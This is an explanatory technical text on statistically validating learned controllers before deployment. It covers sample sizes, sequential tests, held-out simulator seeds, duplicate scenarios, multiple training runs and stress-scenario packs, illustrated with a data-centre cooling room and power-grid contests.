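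The reported success rate of 95.7% can't come from 100 landings, which only give whole percentages. The two approval probabilities exactly match 96 and 99 safe landings out of 100, so the success rates presumably come from a different set of runs.

Jiang and Yang report approving the successful controller at landing 74, but under their prior and threshold, no sequence of results leads to approval at that point. A controller with no unsafe landings reaches approval at landing 58. With one unsafe landing before then, it can't reach approval until landing 92, and with two it would need 123 landings, more than the test included. Approving the controller still looks right, since 99 safe landings in 100 pass the threshold, but the published rule does not reproduce the published saving in test runs.

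The counts of 58 and 92 are each one lower than the 59 and 93 in the table above. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, proved that with a uniform prior, the Bayesian count is always exactly one below the Clopper–Pearson count. The uniform prior therefore gives testers a more natural interpretation but saves only one test run.

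Only a different prior can substantially reduce the number of test days needed, and that prior has to be justified. A prior of Beta(1, 200) on the breach rate has the same effect as adding 199 clean days to the record. With it, a tester needs only 99 clean days to rule out a 1% rate, compared with 298 under the uniform prior. If those 199 days stand for experience with an earlier version of the controller, the justification depends on the new version behaving like the old one.

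Even priors that sound neutral can shorten the test. Betschinske and colleagues note that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for someone with no information, puts more weight on rates near zero than a flat prior does. Using Jeffreys' prior would cut the 26,243 clean hours for the cooling room to about 16,800 with no extra evidence. They recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn knowledge of earlier systems into a prior, partly because small software changes can alter behaviour a lot. That advice seems even more sensible for learned controllers, because retraining produces a new set of weights.

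The Bayesian calculation can also answer a question closer to what the operator cares about, which is the chance of getting through the next year without a breach. With a uniform prior and $n$ clean days behind it, the chance that the next $m$ days are also clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 1,092 clean days, the chance of a clean year is only 75%. Raising it to 95% would take 6,934 clean days, or about 19 years. Littlewood and Wright argue that safety-critical systems should have to meet a target of this kind. A bound on the rate does not show how high the rate could be in the remaining 5% of cases, and people tend to treat the bound as the true rate.

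### Starting again after a breach

If a controller has a breach on day 150 of a 299-day test, fixing something and restarting the count gives it another chance to pass by luck. A controller with a true breach rate of 1% passes a 299-day test 5% of the time, so it passes at least one of ten attempts about 40% of the time. If the team keeps going until it has 299 clean days in a row, it will eventually succeed, on average after about 1,900 simulated days. A simulator can run that many in under an hour, and the final report would show only the 299 clean days.

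Littlewood and Wright met this problem in the assessment of a software-based shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. The target was no more than one failure per thousand demands, with 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 failure-free demands. The regulator would not accept a system with a known fault, so any failure meant a repair and a new test. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This would discard the failure as well as the successful demands before it, so it is less strict than it sounds.

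Their alternative counts demands across all the attempts. With one failure, the total must reach 6,635. If the failure came on demand 1,000, the repaired system has to complete another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. If it came at the end of the first test, another 2,033 are enough. Under the stricter target, based on the chance of surviving a period of future use, one failure raises the total to at least 9,229, so the second test is always longer than the first.

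This rule gives no credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend that by arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. They also admit that their model ignores the possibility that a repair makes the system worse. That possibility is hard to dismiss for a learned controller, because the "repair" is usually more training, which changes the controller's behaviour everywhere, not only on the day that went wrong. Strictly, the count for a retrained controller starts at zero. The failed attempts still belong in the report, since they affect the probability that a clean record is due to luck.

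Extending a test has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the tester plans for 299 clean days, sees one breach and decides to continue to 473 days. A controller with a true breach rate of 1% now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. A second extension, to 628 days with two breaches allowed in total, raises it to 9.3%. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, identifies uncorrected early or late stopping like this as the source of many forms of "p-hacking", the practice of testing until the result looks significant.

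The landing-controller rule is open to the same objection, because it checks for approval after every landing. A controller just short of the 95% requirement would be falsely approved 3.7% of the time with a single check at landing 100, but 7.8% of the time with a check after every landing. Statisticians disagree about how much this matters in a Bayesian test, since the updated distribution doesn't depend on why the tester stopped. Betschinske and colleagues seem right that anyone who wants a guaranteed maximum rate of false approvals has to take the stopping rule into account. Littlewood and Wright's running totals don't give such a guarantee either.

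### Tests that can stop at any time

Sequential tests solve this by accounting for the repeated checks. The classic one is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. In a one-sided version for the cooling room, the tester picks the limit, 1%, and a rate that a good controller might have, say 0.1%. The test keeps a running score, starting at 1, of how many times as likely the record is at the good rate as at the limit.

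- After a clean day, multiply the score by $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.009.
- After a breach day, multiply it by $0.001/0.01$, or 0.1.
- Approve the controller when the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

$$0.99\times\frac{0.999}{0.99}+0.01\times\frac{0.001}{0.01}=1 ,$$

so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. (This result is known as Ville's inequality.) If the true rate is higher than 1%, the game is worse than fair and the chance is lower still. The tester can therefore look at the score every day and stop whenever it suits, and the risk of false approval never exceeds 5%.

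| Breach days so far | Days needed in a fixed plan | Days needed in the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 332 |
| One | 473 | 587 |
| Two | 628 | 842 |

The sequential test covers every row at once, so the tester doesn't have to choose one in advance, as the fixed plan requires. A controller with a true rate of 0.1% takes about 445 days on average to reach a score of 20, and will eventually reach it even after an unlucky start. A controller near the limit may never reach 20, so the tester also sets a maximum number of days. Stopping before the score reaches 20 can cause a false rejection but not a false approval.

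The choice of 0.1% affects how fast good controllers pass but not the guarantee, which holds as long as the comparison rate is below the limit. Betschinske and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems that compared the permitted rate with a worse one. Such a test can favour a system because its results fit the permitted rate better than the worse one, and it doesn't cap the chance that a system slightly over the limit will pass. They also find that Wald's test rarely finishes sooner than the failure-free minimum, which is consistent with the 332 days it needs here against the minimum of 299. Its advantage is that the tester doesn't have to start again after a breach.

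The same idea can produce an upper bound on the breach rate instead of a yes or no. The tester runs one such test for every possible breach rate and keeps the rates not yet rejected. The result is a confidence sequence, a range that holds at every sample size simultaneously. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this construction to learn a system's transition probabilities and finds the ends of each range by bisection.

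Even if each test can be stopped at any time, the risk of false approval accumulates across tests. An operator who retrains the controller every month will run twelve acceptance tests a year, and if each carries a 5% risk of false approval, the bound on the combined risk passes 100% in the second year. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, fix a total error budget for the whole life of the system. In the simplest form of their scheme, the first test gets 1/2 of the budget, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, so the total never exceeds the budget however many tests follow.

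With a 1% limit and a total error budget of 5%, the clean-record test then requires 368 clean days on the first attempt, 477 on the second, 546 on the third and 766 on the tenth. The risk of a false approval across all ten attempts is at most 4.5%, compared with about 40% for ten attempts at 299 days each. The extra days take very little time to run in a simulator, so this looks like the better way to let a team try again. Tangri and Calliess's full method wastes less of the error budget because it passes a successful test's allowance on to later tests.

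Their own tests limit the average cost rather than the breach rate. They estimate a candidate's cost without running it, using records of the controller already in service, reweighted by how likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions. But the budget scheme works with any valid test.

### What the calculations assume

All these numbers assume that the runs are independent. In a simulator, the tester can arrange this by giving every episode a fresh environment seed and a full reset, as GS and colleagues do, so that no disturbance or hidden state carries over between runs. The Poisson version also assumes that breaches occur at a constant rate and that one breach doesn't make the next more likely.

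They also assume that the controller, including its safety filter and fallback, stays the same throughout testing, and that nobody chose it based on its results in these runs.

Finally, the runs must come from the operational profile, the mix of conditions the controller will meet in service. The formulas still hold even if a heatwave carries a hundred times the risk of a mild day, as long as the tester draws days at random in the proportions expected in service, because $p$ is then the average risk over that mix. For the reactor, the testers first drew a type of emergency, such as a pipe break, and then details such as its size and location.

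It was convenient to run those demands in batches, one type of emergency at a time. Littlewood and Wright point out that the testers then had to complete every batch before reaching a verdict. Likewise, if a tester simulates the cooling room's winter days first, 299 clean days from January and February don't support any claim about the whole year. If the simulator never produces a failed pump, even 1,092 clean days from all seasons bound the breach rate only for a plant whose pumps never fail.

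## What do held-out seeds show, and what do they leave untested?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that each test day is an independent draw from service conditions. Testers usually get such draws by running the simulator on environment seeds not used for training or tuning. But a new seed only guarantees new random numbers. The simulated day may still closely resemble one the controller trained on, or the team may have picked the controller because it did well on the test days. Even a fair test covers only the controller that was run, not others produced by the same training recipe.

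### Three sets of seeds

For the cooling room, the team could use seeds 1 to 100,000 for training, the next 10,000 for validation and all higher seeds for acceptance. The training seeds can be used without restriction, so the algorithm can train on them repeatedly and engineers can study them when they design the reward.

Validation seeds are for decisions about the controller, such as which saved version to keep or how much margin the safety filter needs. The team can run them as often as it likes, but the breach rate on these seeds doesn't belong in the acceptance claim.

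Acceptance seeds are used once, to decide whether one frozen controller passes. If the controller fails and an engineer replays the failed day to find out why, that day becomes development material. The team can move it to the validation set, but the next acceptance test needs new seeds.

Holding out seeds takes very little effort in a simulator. Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, plan control actions for plants whose dynamics are only partly known, with a vertical farm as their case study. Their bound on the breach probability holds only if nobody used the validation scenarios (this section's "acceptance episodes") to design or adapt the controller. They don't consider this restrictive, because their generator can produce as many independent scenarios as the test needs.

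Each of their scenarios also draws a set of plant parameters that fits the measured data, so the test covers uncertainty about the plant as well as its surroundings. A seed for the cooling room could likewise set the room's heat capacity and the wear on the fans, which many simulators would keep fixed.

In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language models to pick actions from a menu. They logged test scores every 10 to 25 updates to draw learning curves, which they point out "permits adaptive peeking". They therefore report the final version of each model rather than the one with the best test score, which removes the most direct bias. An operator can do better by not running the acceptance seeds until the controller is frozen.

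For a later and stricter test, Chen and colleagues fixed the list of seeds in advance and recorded its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the list. For the newer models, they also checked a hash of the saved weights before and after the evaluation. A supplier and an operator who don't fully trust each other could use the same method, with the supplier handing over the hash of the frozen controller before the operator draws the seeds.

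The log should record the generated conditions as well as the seed numbers. Chen and colleagues found that about 7% of one set of harder test puzzles could differ between runs of the program, because part of their generator did not depend on the seed alone. With a fault like that, rerunning the seed of a failed day may not reproduce that day's conditions.

### From memorised levels to untouched problems

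Reinforcement learning researchers used to routinely test agents in the same environments they had trained them in. In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* how misleading this could be. They built CoinRun, a platform game that generates each level from a seed, then trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones. Even agents trained on 16,000 levels did better on those levels than on new ones. A controller trained on a few hundred simulated days could likewise do worse on new days, and testing it on the training days would not reveal this.

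Separate seeds for training and testing are now common, and some groups also check the test set itself. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They chose the settings using validation data and measured success on 1,024 test problems, then on 2,048 problems that were in neither the training nor the test data. Their main method's success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%, and the competing methods also fell by about two points. The new problems may have been a little harder, but the drop was small and didn't change the ranking much, so the result is mildly reassuring about the original test.

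### When a new seed repeats an old situation

The same group found a much bigger problem in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their image-based version uses a 6 × 6 board with one box, and its 65,535 training seeds generate only 21,495 distinct boards. Of the 128 benchmark seeds, 107 give a board that also occurs in the training pool, even after removing the 256 seeds set aside for choosing between versions. Those 256 seeds give 249 distinct boards, 205 of which also occur in the remaining pool.

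So the seeds were properly separate, and most of the situations were not. (The counts refer to the boards that training could have used. A given run may not have met all of them.)

Chen and colleagues then built a new test set of 1,024 puzzles, none of which exactly matched a training board. They had to discard 4,828 of 5,881 candidates as matches, so a fresh seed had about an 82% chance of repeating a training board. Models that had scored between 83% and 86% on the benchmark lost 4.7 to 7.9 points on the new set.

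Chen and colleagues don't claim that memorisation explains that loss. Filtering out the matches leaves boards that the generator rarely produces, and those may be harder for any player. Even after filtering, 728 of the 1,024 puzzles in the new set are rotated or reflected copies of training boards. The number rises to 914 if boards also count as the same when they differ only in the player's starting square and the player could walk from one square to the other without pushing a box.

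Repeats don't necessarily invalidate an acceptance test. If the controller faced only puzzles from this generator in use, about four in five of those would also repeat a training board, and the plain held-out score would be the right estimate. Repeats become a problem when the generator is a small stand-in for a more varied environment, as it usually is for a physical plant.

Suppose the simulator for the cooling room draws each day's weather at random from ten recorded years, or 3,650 days, and adds fresh sensor noise. A controller that trains for 10,000 one-day episodes will train on about 94% of those days, so most held-out seeds repeat a training day with different noise. The test mostly measures how the controller handles weather it has already trained on, and it doesn't cover weather outside the ten-year record, such as next summer's.

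### Holding out weather, load and faults

The remedy is to split the content before the seeds. With ten years of weather, the team could train on six, validate on two and keep two for acceptance. It should hold out whole years, or at least whole seasons, rather than scattered days. If a hot Tuesday is used for training and the next day for acceptance, the weather will be nearly the same and the room may even start at the same temperature.

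Load needs similar treatment. If the heat load comes from the records of twenty customers, testing whether the controller can handle a new customer requires setting aside all the records of some customers, say four, rather than random hours from all twenty.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, hold out partners. Their learned controller runs the main engine of a simulated lunar lander while a partner runs the side thrusters. They train it with 45 simulated partners and test it with 50 others from outside the training pool. Every episode starts from a random position, so new seeds with the training partners would have produced new episodes, but would not have tested cooperation with an unfamiliar partner, as they wanted to do.

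Fault types are harder to hold out because there are few of them. A team might train the controller with failed pumps and stuck sensors and reserve drifting sensors for the test. Passing then shows that the controller copes with one fault it never trained on, which is weak evidence that it would cope with faults nobody thought to simulate. Because the test covers one difficult condition, its result should stay out of the overall breach rate unless the fault appears in the test as often as it does in service.

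Holding out whole years leaves little weather in the acceptance set. The tester can still simulate 1,092 days by running two years with different noise and loads, but those days contain only two summers and perhaps three or four heatwaves. If no breach occurs, the 0.27% bound from the previous section applies only to days drawn from those two years. With just two years sampled, the 95% upper bound on the share of weather years containing a breach is 78% ($1-0.05^{1/2}$).

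A statistical weather generator can supply more years, but the claim then depends on how well it reproduces rare heatwaves. Records from other sites with a similar climate seem safer where they exist. Another option is to train ten times, leaving out a different year each time and testing on it. This uses all ten years, but it tests ten different controllers, and the operator may install one that is not among them.

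### Checking for duplicates

In a puzzle, a program can find duplicates by comparing boards square by square. In the cooling room, sensor noise makes every simulated day unique, so an exact comparison would find no duplicates. The tester should first remove the noise, then compare the weather, load, faults and starting temperature, and count any exact match as a replay.

The tester next checks for near-duplicates. For each acceptance day, the tester finds the most similar training day and records how much the two differ, for example as the largest hourly differences in outdoor temperature and heat load. The same hot day with its load shifted by ten minutes is, like a rotated board, hardly a new test.

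Deleting all the near-duplicates would over-represent unusual days in the test, as it did with the puzzles. It seems better to keep them and report the breach rate separately for familiar and unfamiliar days. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 acceptance days and ten have a breach. If 800 of the days closely resemble a training day and contain two of the breaches, the rate is 0.25% on familiar days and 4% on the other 200. The overall rate of 1% is right if the controller meets the same mix of days in service, but the operator also knows that a run of unfamiliar weather could be sixteen times as risky as familiar weather.

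The thermostat can help explain such a gap. It was never trained, so it can't have memorised any days. If its breach rate is also much higher on the unfamiliar days, those days are probably just hard. If it does equally well on both groups, the learned controller more likely depends on having seen similar days.

These checks have a limitation that also affected the puzzle study. Chen and colleagues compared only starting positions, so they could have missed different boards that lead to the same position after a few moves. Similarly, days in the cooling room that begin quite differently can reach the same state by the afternoon.

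### Choosing among candidates

In the earlier example, at least one of twenty candidates with a 2% breach rate was likely to complete 100 days without a breach by luck. With ten candidates, the chance is still 76% ($1-(1-0.98^{100})^{10}$). Running all ten on the same 100 days makes the comparison fairer and lowers this chance, because their results are then correlated.

Picking the best candidate is still sensible, and a test on new days quickly exposes one that did well by luck. If the limit is 1%, a controller whose true breach rate is 2% of days has only a 0.24% chance of getting through 299 new days without a breach.

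One subtle mistake is to count the 100 clean validation days towards the 299 and run only 199 more. If ten controllers each have a true rate of exactly 1%, at least one will almost certainly have a clean record after 100 days, and a controller with that record has a 13.5% chance of staying clean for another 199. The risk of false approval is then about 13%, not 5%.

Choosing the best of several training runs can change how a method compares with a competitor. Chen and colleagues trained the same recipe three times, and the runs solved 82.8%, 83.3% and 88.3% of the image-based puzzles. The reported result for a competing method was 87.9%, which is below their best run but above their average of 84.8%. They label the 88.3% as a maximum picked in retrospect and say it doesn't establish a reliable lead.

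### Sharing the permitted error

A team may instead want to give several candidates a full acceptance test, so that it has a spare if one fails. The permitted error must then cover all of them. Lefringhausen and colleagues do this inside an automatic search. Their program computes a plan, counts its breaches on a set of validation scenarios and adjusts how heavily the next plan should weigh safety against cost. It tests each new plan on an entirely new set. Earlier results can guide the search without undermining the guarantee, because no plan depends on the scenarios used to test it.

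Before starting, they fix the largest number of attempts, $n_{\max}$. If the overall chance of a wrong certificate should be at most $\beta$, each attempt gets

$$\beta_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{\beta}{n_{\max}} .$$

By the union bound, the overall chance of error is then at most $\beta$, even if the candidates are not independent. The team can therefore choose any candidate that passes. Lefringhausen and colleagues take the certified plan with the lowest cost, and the cooling team could take the controller that saves the most electricity.

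With ten candidates, a 1% limit and an overall error of 5%, each candidate is allowed an error of 0.5% and needs 528 clean days, compared with 299 for a single candidate. Testing all ten takes 5,280 days. Running each candidate for 100 validation days, choosing one and testing it on 299 fresh days takes 1,299. The second plan will usually be enough, but if the chosen controller fails, testing another at 5% could raise the overall error above 5%.

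Equal shares make more sense than Tangri and Calliess's decreasing shares when the team will test all ten. Decreasing shares suit a team that expects to pass early or doesn't know how many attempts there will be.

Splitting the allowed error among several controllers raises the upper bound on the breach rate proportionally less when the test is large and allows some breaches. If a controller has 50 breach days in 10,000, the upper bound is about 0.63% at 95% confidence and 0.71% at 99.5%, the level for each controller when ten split a 5% error equally. Even with a large test, a supplier who tests ten controllers and submits one report has made ten attempts.

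### One controller or the whole recipe

All the claims so far concern a single frozen controller. An operator needs a claim about the training recipe only if it wants to install retrained versions without giving each one a full acceptance test.

Suppose ten runs of a recipe produce ten controllers, and each completes 1,000 episodes without a breach. If all 10,000 episodes are treated as independent, the upper bound on the average breach rate of these ten controllers is 0.03% at 95% confidence. The bound for any single controller, based on its own 1,000 episodes, is 0.3%.

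The eleventh controller is another matter. For a claim about future training runs, the sample contains ten runs, however many episodes each one completed. Let $b$ be the share of runs that produce a bad controller, here one so bad that 1,000 episodes would be practically certain to expose it. With ten training runs in place of test days, the clean-record formula gives a 95% upper bound of

$$b = 1-0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\% .$$

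Up to about a quarter of future training runs could therefore go wrong, even though the pooled breach rate looks like 0.03% or less. If those runs breach in half their episodes, the recipe's true average breach rate could be as high as 13%.

Slightly unsafe controllers add to the problem. A controller with a true breach rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a breach, so some of the ten apparently good controllers could be slightly unsafe.

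Ruling out that more than 5% of training runs produce a bad controller takes 59 runs without a bad one, and ruling out more than 1% takes 299, the same numbers as for test days. A fast simulator can make this many runs practical. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of safety tasks that run entirely on a graphics processor, where one full training run on a simple robot-arm task takes 13 minutes. At that speed, 59 runs would take about 13 hours and 299 about 65. Most industrial simulators are much slower, and for those it will usually be easier to test each new controller before installing it.

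### Pooled results and per-seed results

Episodes from the same controller resemble each other because they share its faults. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) shows how strong the effect can be. Yun, Li and Azizan trained every method with ten seeds and tested each controller for 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated vehicle is given a path that swings 2.5 m to either side of the centre line, but a hard constraint requires it to stay within 1.8 m of that line.

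The table gives the share of episodes without a breach for three of the methods. SAC-Lag adjusts a penalty during training, CPO limits the expected cost at each update, and MPS can switch to a recovery policy during operation. The per-seed column gives the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the ten controllers, and its 95% interval.

| Method | All 10,000 episodes | Per-seed average | 95% interval |
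|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 30.0% | 16.7% | 0–66.7% |
| CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% | 32.5–99.6% |
| MPS | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.5–98.2% |

If the 10,000 SAC-Lag episodes were independent, the 30.0% would be accurate to within about one percentage point, but the interval across controllers is almost 67 points wide. The two intervals are for slightly different averages, which explains little of the difference in width. The MPS controllers are all about equally safe, and their breach rate of roughly 2% looks like a stable property of the method.

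A standard formula shows how much clustering reduces the evidence about a recipe. With $k$ training runs and $m$ episodes each, the episodes are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ measures how alike the episodes of one controller are. It is 0 if all controllers have the same breach rate, and 1 if each controller either always breaches or never does. With ten runs of 1,000 episodes, a $\rho$ of 0.01 leaves 910 effective episodes and a $\rho$ of 0.1 leaves 99. Running ten times as many episodes per controller would raise the 99 only to 100, so the team would have to train more controllers.

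The interquartile mean over seeds is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it leaves out the worst quarter of the controllers, which matter most for safety. This is probably why CPO looks better per seed than in the pooled figure.

Yun and colleagues also tested a method with a heavy fixed penalty on a quadrotor that must stay below a 3 m ceiling. The per-seed average was 100% safe, but the quadrotor was safe in 99.9% of all 10,000 episodes, so about ten had a breach. If all the breaches came from one controller, its breach rate was about 1%, ten times the pooled rate. The main results give the largest excursion, 4 mm, but not the worst controller's breach rate.

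A report on a training recipe should list the breach count for every training seed and point out the worst, though the worst of ten will look bad partly by chance. If ten controllers all had a true breach rate of 1% and each ran 1,000 episodes, the highest count would typically be about 15 breaches, not 10. A count of 15 is therefore no reason to suspect that one controller is different, but a count of 60 would be.

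A method's design is sometimes a better reason to trust it than the number of clean runs. Yun and colleagues' method had no breaches in any of its 10,000 episodes on either task. It corrects every action with a fixed layer that keeps a safe way back available, and they prove that this layer protects any policy, however badly trained, provided the model of the vehicle is right. When they removed the layer from the trained quadrotor controllers, the share of safe episodes fell to zero. Because the safety came from a part that doesn't change with the training seed, an eleventh run should be as safe as the first ten, and the remaining doubt is about whether the vehicle model is right.

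### How many training seeds are enough?

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly results settle as the number of training seeds grows. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks, then calculated the 95% confidence interval of the final score from the first two seeds, the first three, and so on. They expressed half the interval's width as a percentage of the mean, averaged over the algorithms and over reward and cost.

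| Training seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% of the mean |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | about 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest |

They concluded that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, though they used ten for their main results. On the hardest tasks the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because the algorithm occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

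On two of the eight tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later runs differed. A reader could not have known this from the three-seed results alone. If a recipe fails in one training run out of twenty, 86% of three-seed experiments and 60% of ten-seed experiments will include no failed run.

These widths describe average reward and average cost, not breach rates. Five seeds may be enough to compare two algorithms on a typical task, but they are far too few to show that bad training runs are rare. Even if all five runs are good, up to 45% of future runs could still be bad.

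The problem is most severe when a team searches through many recipes. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite parts of reinforcement learning algorithms and keeps the versions that train the best agents. Training all 230 programs in a search in full would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, so the method screens them with short runs on one seed, gives the better ones longer runs on two seeds, and trains only the best five in full on three seeds. The program with the highest score at this last stage wins. This reduces the compute to about 87 GPU-hours, but the winning score will tend to be too high because it is the highest of five noisy averages.

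One winning program, for a robot arm that picks up and places an object, shows how noisy such an average can be. Its three training runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The mean is 964.7, which is 141 times the original algorithm's 6.8, but two of the three runs scored below the original. Li and colleagues cite these scores as a reason why full-length training doesn't remove the uncertainty. The fair way to measure such a winner is to train it again on seeds that weren't used to choose it. A safety claim also requires counting how many of those runs produce a controller that passes.

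## What belongs in a stress-scenario pack, and what does passing it show?

If a cooling unit fails on one day in a thousand, a test of 1,092 randomly drawn days will include about one such failure on average, and a third of such tests will include none. Passing every held-out seed is therefore weak evidence that the controller can cope with rare faults. A stress-scenario pack covers these faults with a fixed, documented set of difficult conditions that every candidate must face, however rarely they occur in service.

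### From hazards to scenarios

The pack should start from a hazard analysis, a systematic list of the ways a process can come to harm. The cooling room reaches 27 °C only if heat enters faster than the cooling removes it for long enough, so the analyst looks for what could cause that imbalance. The heat load may be extreme. A cooling unit may fail, or lose capacity slowly as dust collects. A command may arrive late, or have no effect because a valve has stuck. The controller may choose too little cooling because its temperature reading is noisy, biased or missing. Each cause becomes a scenario, and readers of the list can see which causes the tester left out.

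Published fault models can help specify the scenarios. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, test controllers for electricity grids by corrupting their readings while leaving the simulated grid untouched. At each step, their program has a set probability of corrupting one reading. It replaces the reading with zero one time in five and otherwise multiplies it by a random factor. The fault lasts 30 minutes on average. They also count how many of the controller's decisions change, which can expose a weakness before it causes a failure.

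### What to fix before the first run

The test plan should state each scenario's parameters, severity levels, pass condition and number of repeats, and whether any controller could pass it. Suppose the computers in the cooling room give off up to 80 kW of heat, two cooling units can each remove 60 kW, and one unit fails. The room warms by 0.01 °C a minute for every kilowatt of heat that isn't removed.

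| Heat load | Length of failure | Temperature rise | Who can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 kW | 60 minutes | none | any controller that turns up the other unit |
| 70 kW | 20 minutes | 2 °C | only a controller that already had the room below 25 °C |
| 80 kW | 60 minutes | 12 °C | nobody |

The middle level is the most informative because a learned controller that saves electricity by holding the room at 26 °C will fail it, while the thermostat, which keeps the room at roughly 22–24 °C, will pass. To pass the last level, a controller would need the room below 15 °C beforehand, and the limit on the supply air makes that impossible. The last level can still show how long each controller runs before failing, but it doesn't belong in a pass mark.

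This calculation is easy because the room is simple. In a complicated plant, one successful run by any controller proves that a scenario is possible, but if every available controller fails, a better one might still succeed.

The choice of severity also needs a justification, which can come from maintenance records or from the size of error that existing checks would miss. Tjhay and colleagues limit their deliberate attacks to 10% of a reading, citing earlier work that found the grid's own data checks can't detect errors up to that size.

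For the cooling room, the controller passes if it breaches neither hard constraint in any repeat. The test should not require the minimum electricity saving, because under stress the operator wants graceful degradation, where performance drops but the constraints still hold.

Repeats are useful only if something varies between them. The plan keeps the fault the same, while a new random seed for each repeat varies the fault's timing, the weather and the noise. If 59 repeats at a given severity level all finish without a breach, they rule out a breach rate above 5% under those conditions, with 95% confidence.

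### A small pack for the cooling room

| Scenario | Milder level | Harsher level |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | typical error 0.3 °C | 1 °C |
| Sensor bias | reads 0.5 °C low all day | 1.5 °C low |
| Sensor loss | reading freezes for 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Actuation delay | commands take effect 2 minutes late | 5 minutes late |
| Sticking | cooling stays at its last setting for 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
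| Equipment failure | one unit out for 60 minutes at 55 kW | 20 minutes at 70 kW |
| Extreme demand | 80 kW load, hot weather cuts capacity to 100 kW | 85 kW |
| Slow drift | dust removes 10% of capacity over 90 days | 25% |
| Combination | harsher equipment failure plus a 0.5 °C bias | 1 °C bias |

A controller that matches the cooling to the heat load and holds the room near 23 °C could pass every row if the load changes slowly. The fallback thermostat could not, because with a five-minute delay and an 80 kW load, it calls for cooling at 24 °C and the room warms another 4 °C before any arrives. The operator should know this whether or not the learned controller is accepted.

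A one-day episode is too short to show slow drift. The tester can run 90-day episodes or start ordinary one-day episodes at different stages of the drift. The second option takes less time to run but misses any effect that builds up in the controller's own behaviour.

Combinations of faults matter because a controller can handle each fault alone and still fail when they coincide. Suppose it holds the sensor reading at 24.5 °C. The harsher equipment failure alone takes the room to 26.5 °C, and a 1 °C sensor bias alone puts it at 25.5 °C. Together they take it to 27.5 °C. The eight single faults form 28 pairs, and testing every pair at several levels takes many tests, so it makes sense to start with pairs that share a cause, such as a heatwave that raises demand and also makes a cooling unit more likely to fail.

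The table has 18 conditions. If the operator wants 95% confidence in all 18 claims at once, the permitted 5% chance of error is divided among them, and each condition needs 115 clean repeats instead of 59.

The log must also show that the planned stress took place. If the valve sticks at the setting the controller would have commanded anyway, the run doesn't test how the controller handles the fault. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in driving simulators that generate traffic in response to the car. It separates the conditions a tester requested from those the simulator produced, and counts only valid, non-duplicate runs as evidence. In its main experiment, the simulator fully realised 304 of the 360 requested runs. In the cooling room, if only 40 of the 59 repeats contain a real fault, a record with no breaches rules out only breach rates above 7.2%, rather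 than those above 5%.

### The power-network contests

Learning to Run a Power Network is a series of contests backed by the French grid operator RTE. Each entry is a controller, or "agent", that operates a simulated transmission grid in five-minute steps. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, its power shifts to other lines, and the failures can cascade. The run ends in a blackout as soon as any demand goes unmet.

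*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, which had two tracks. Each track ended with 24 hidden week-long scenarios, two for each month of the year. The organisers picked them to represent varied problems that operators face, such as overloads from high demand or high renewable output.

On the robustness track, a program called the opponent disconnected one of ten lines for four hours once a day, at a random time, favouring those carrying more current than usual (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020, *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*). On the adaptability track, teams trained on energy mixes with 10% to 30% renewables and then faced mixes they had not seen.

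A score of 0 meant doing no better than an agent that never acts, and 80 meant finishing the week. An agent could earn another 20 points by operating more cheaply, but none did. A team from Baidu came first on both tracks, with averages of 59.26 and 51.06. Agents also earned points for surviving part of a week, so these averages are not percentages of weeks completed.

The 24 robustness weeks included nine that no agent finished, nearly all of them in winter. Marot and colleagues judged afterwards that four of the nine looked feasible by rerouting power, three would also have required changing power plants' output, and two were nearly impossible with the actions available. The other track had seven weeks that no agent finished, and three of those appeared infeasible because the grid was already badly overloaded at the start.

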